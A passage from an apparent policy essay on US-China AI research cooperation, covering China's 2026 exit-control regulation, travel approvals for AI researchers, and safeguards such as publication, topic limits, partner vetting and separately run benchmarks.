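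A Chinese researcher may thus have a legal duty not to answer a foreign partner's questions about a project. But the existence of a military project isn't always secret. You Zheng, for example, published the title, sponsor and budget of Tsinghua's project. Partners can still ask whether a group has military funding without asking what the money is for, and some researchers will be free to answer.

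China tightened its rules on foreign travel with a regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on July 31 that Premier Li Qiang had signed it. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken technology export rules and may have endangered China's industrial or technological security. The article sets time limits for several other exit bans but none for this one. Officials must give the person written reasons unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

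As written, the regulation applies only to people who have broken a rule. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, points out that the regulation doesn't create a general requirement to get approval before going abroad. Openly publishing a paper on adversarial examples wouldn't normally violate export rules, though carrying restricted software to a conference might. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can easily adjust what counts as a security matter, and that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how broadly the rules apply.

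Less formal controls probably affect more AI researchers. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to travel abroad. In September it reported that some founders and executives in AI and chips also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, even for short holidays. 吳 (2026) summarizes the reporting in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* and adds that China already restricted travel by key university researchers. The controls are not a complete ban, and the details come from unnamed sources, so outsiders don't know how many academics they cover.

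These controls probably favor sending well-known scientists whose trips the government supports to the dialogues over younger researchers who do the experiments. American visa rules also keep some graduates of Chinese universities out of the United States. A meeting in Singapore avoids the visa rules, but Chinese participants still need Chinese approval to travel. For a meeting in Shanghai, they need neither an American visa nor that approval.

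### Safeguards in use

Publishing the results is the simplest safeguard, and both IDAIS and the Singapore meetings use it. Publication gives every country the same text and lets outsiders see what the participants agreed on, though not what they said in informal conversations.

The Singapore organizers also limit the topics to technical research on general-purpose AI, leaving out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They look for "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing, and make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Military subjects can still come up. The 2026 agenda suggests testing whether general vision models could help people misuse autonomous drones. Experts can safely agree that this matters, but a joint experiment on it would need much tighter limits.

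Some funders ask scientists to examine the research group as well as the university. Bucknall and colleagues cite guidance from the German Research Foundation, Germany's main funder of basic research, among the rules under which academics should consider how others might misuse the results and whether a partner has military links. Scientists may also have to check sanctions lists and export rules. This vetting can distinguish a chatbot researcher from a missile laboratory on the same campus, but it relies partly on what the partner is willing and allowed to disclose.

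Two groups developing a joint benchmark for chatbots could combine these safeguards. They would first declare their funders and agree to use only public models and data. Each would run the tests on its own computers, so neither would need access to the other's systems. They would leave out cyberattacks and weapons, and would give developers time to fix any serious weakness before publishing it.

The groups should also agree at the start on what they will publish and when, because the Chinese university has to review the results for secrets before release. If it objected late in the project, the foreign group could lose access to work it had helped produce. Putting the code in a public repository from the first day would reduce that risk and leave less unpublished material for either side to pass to its military.
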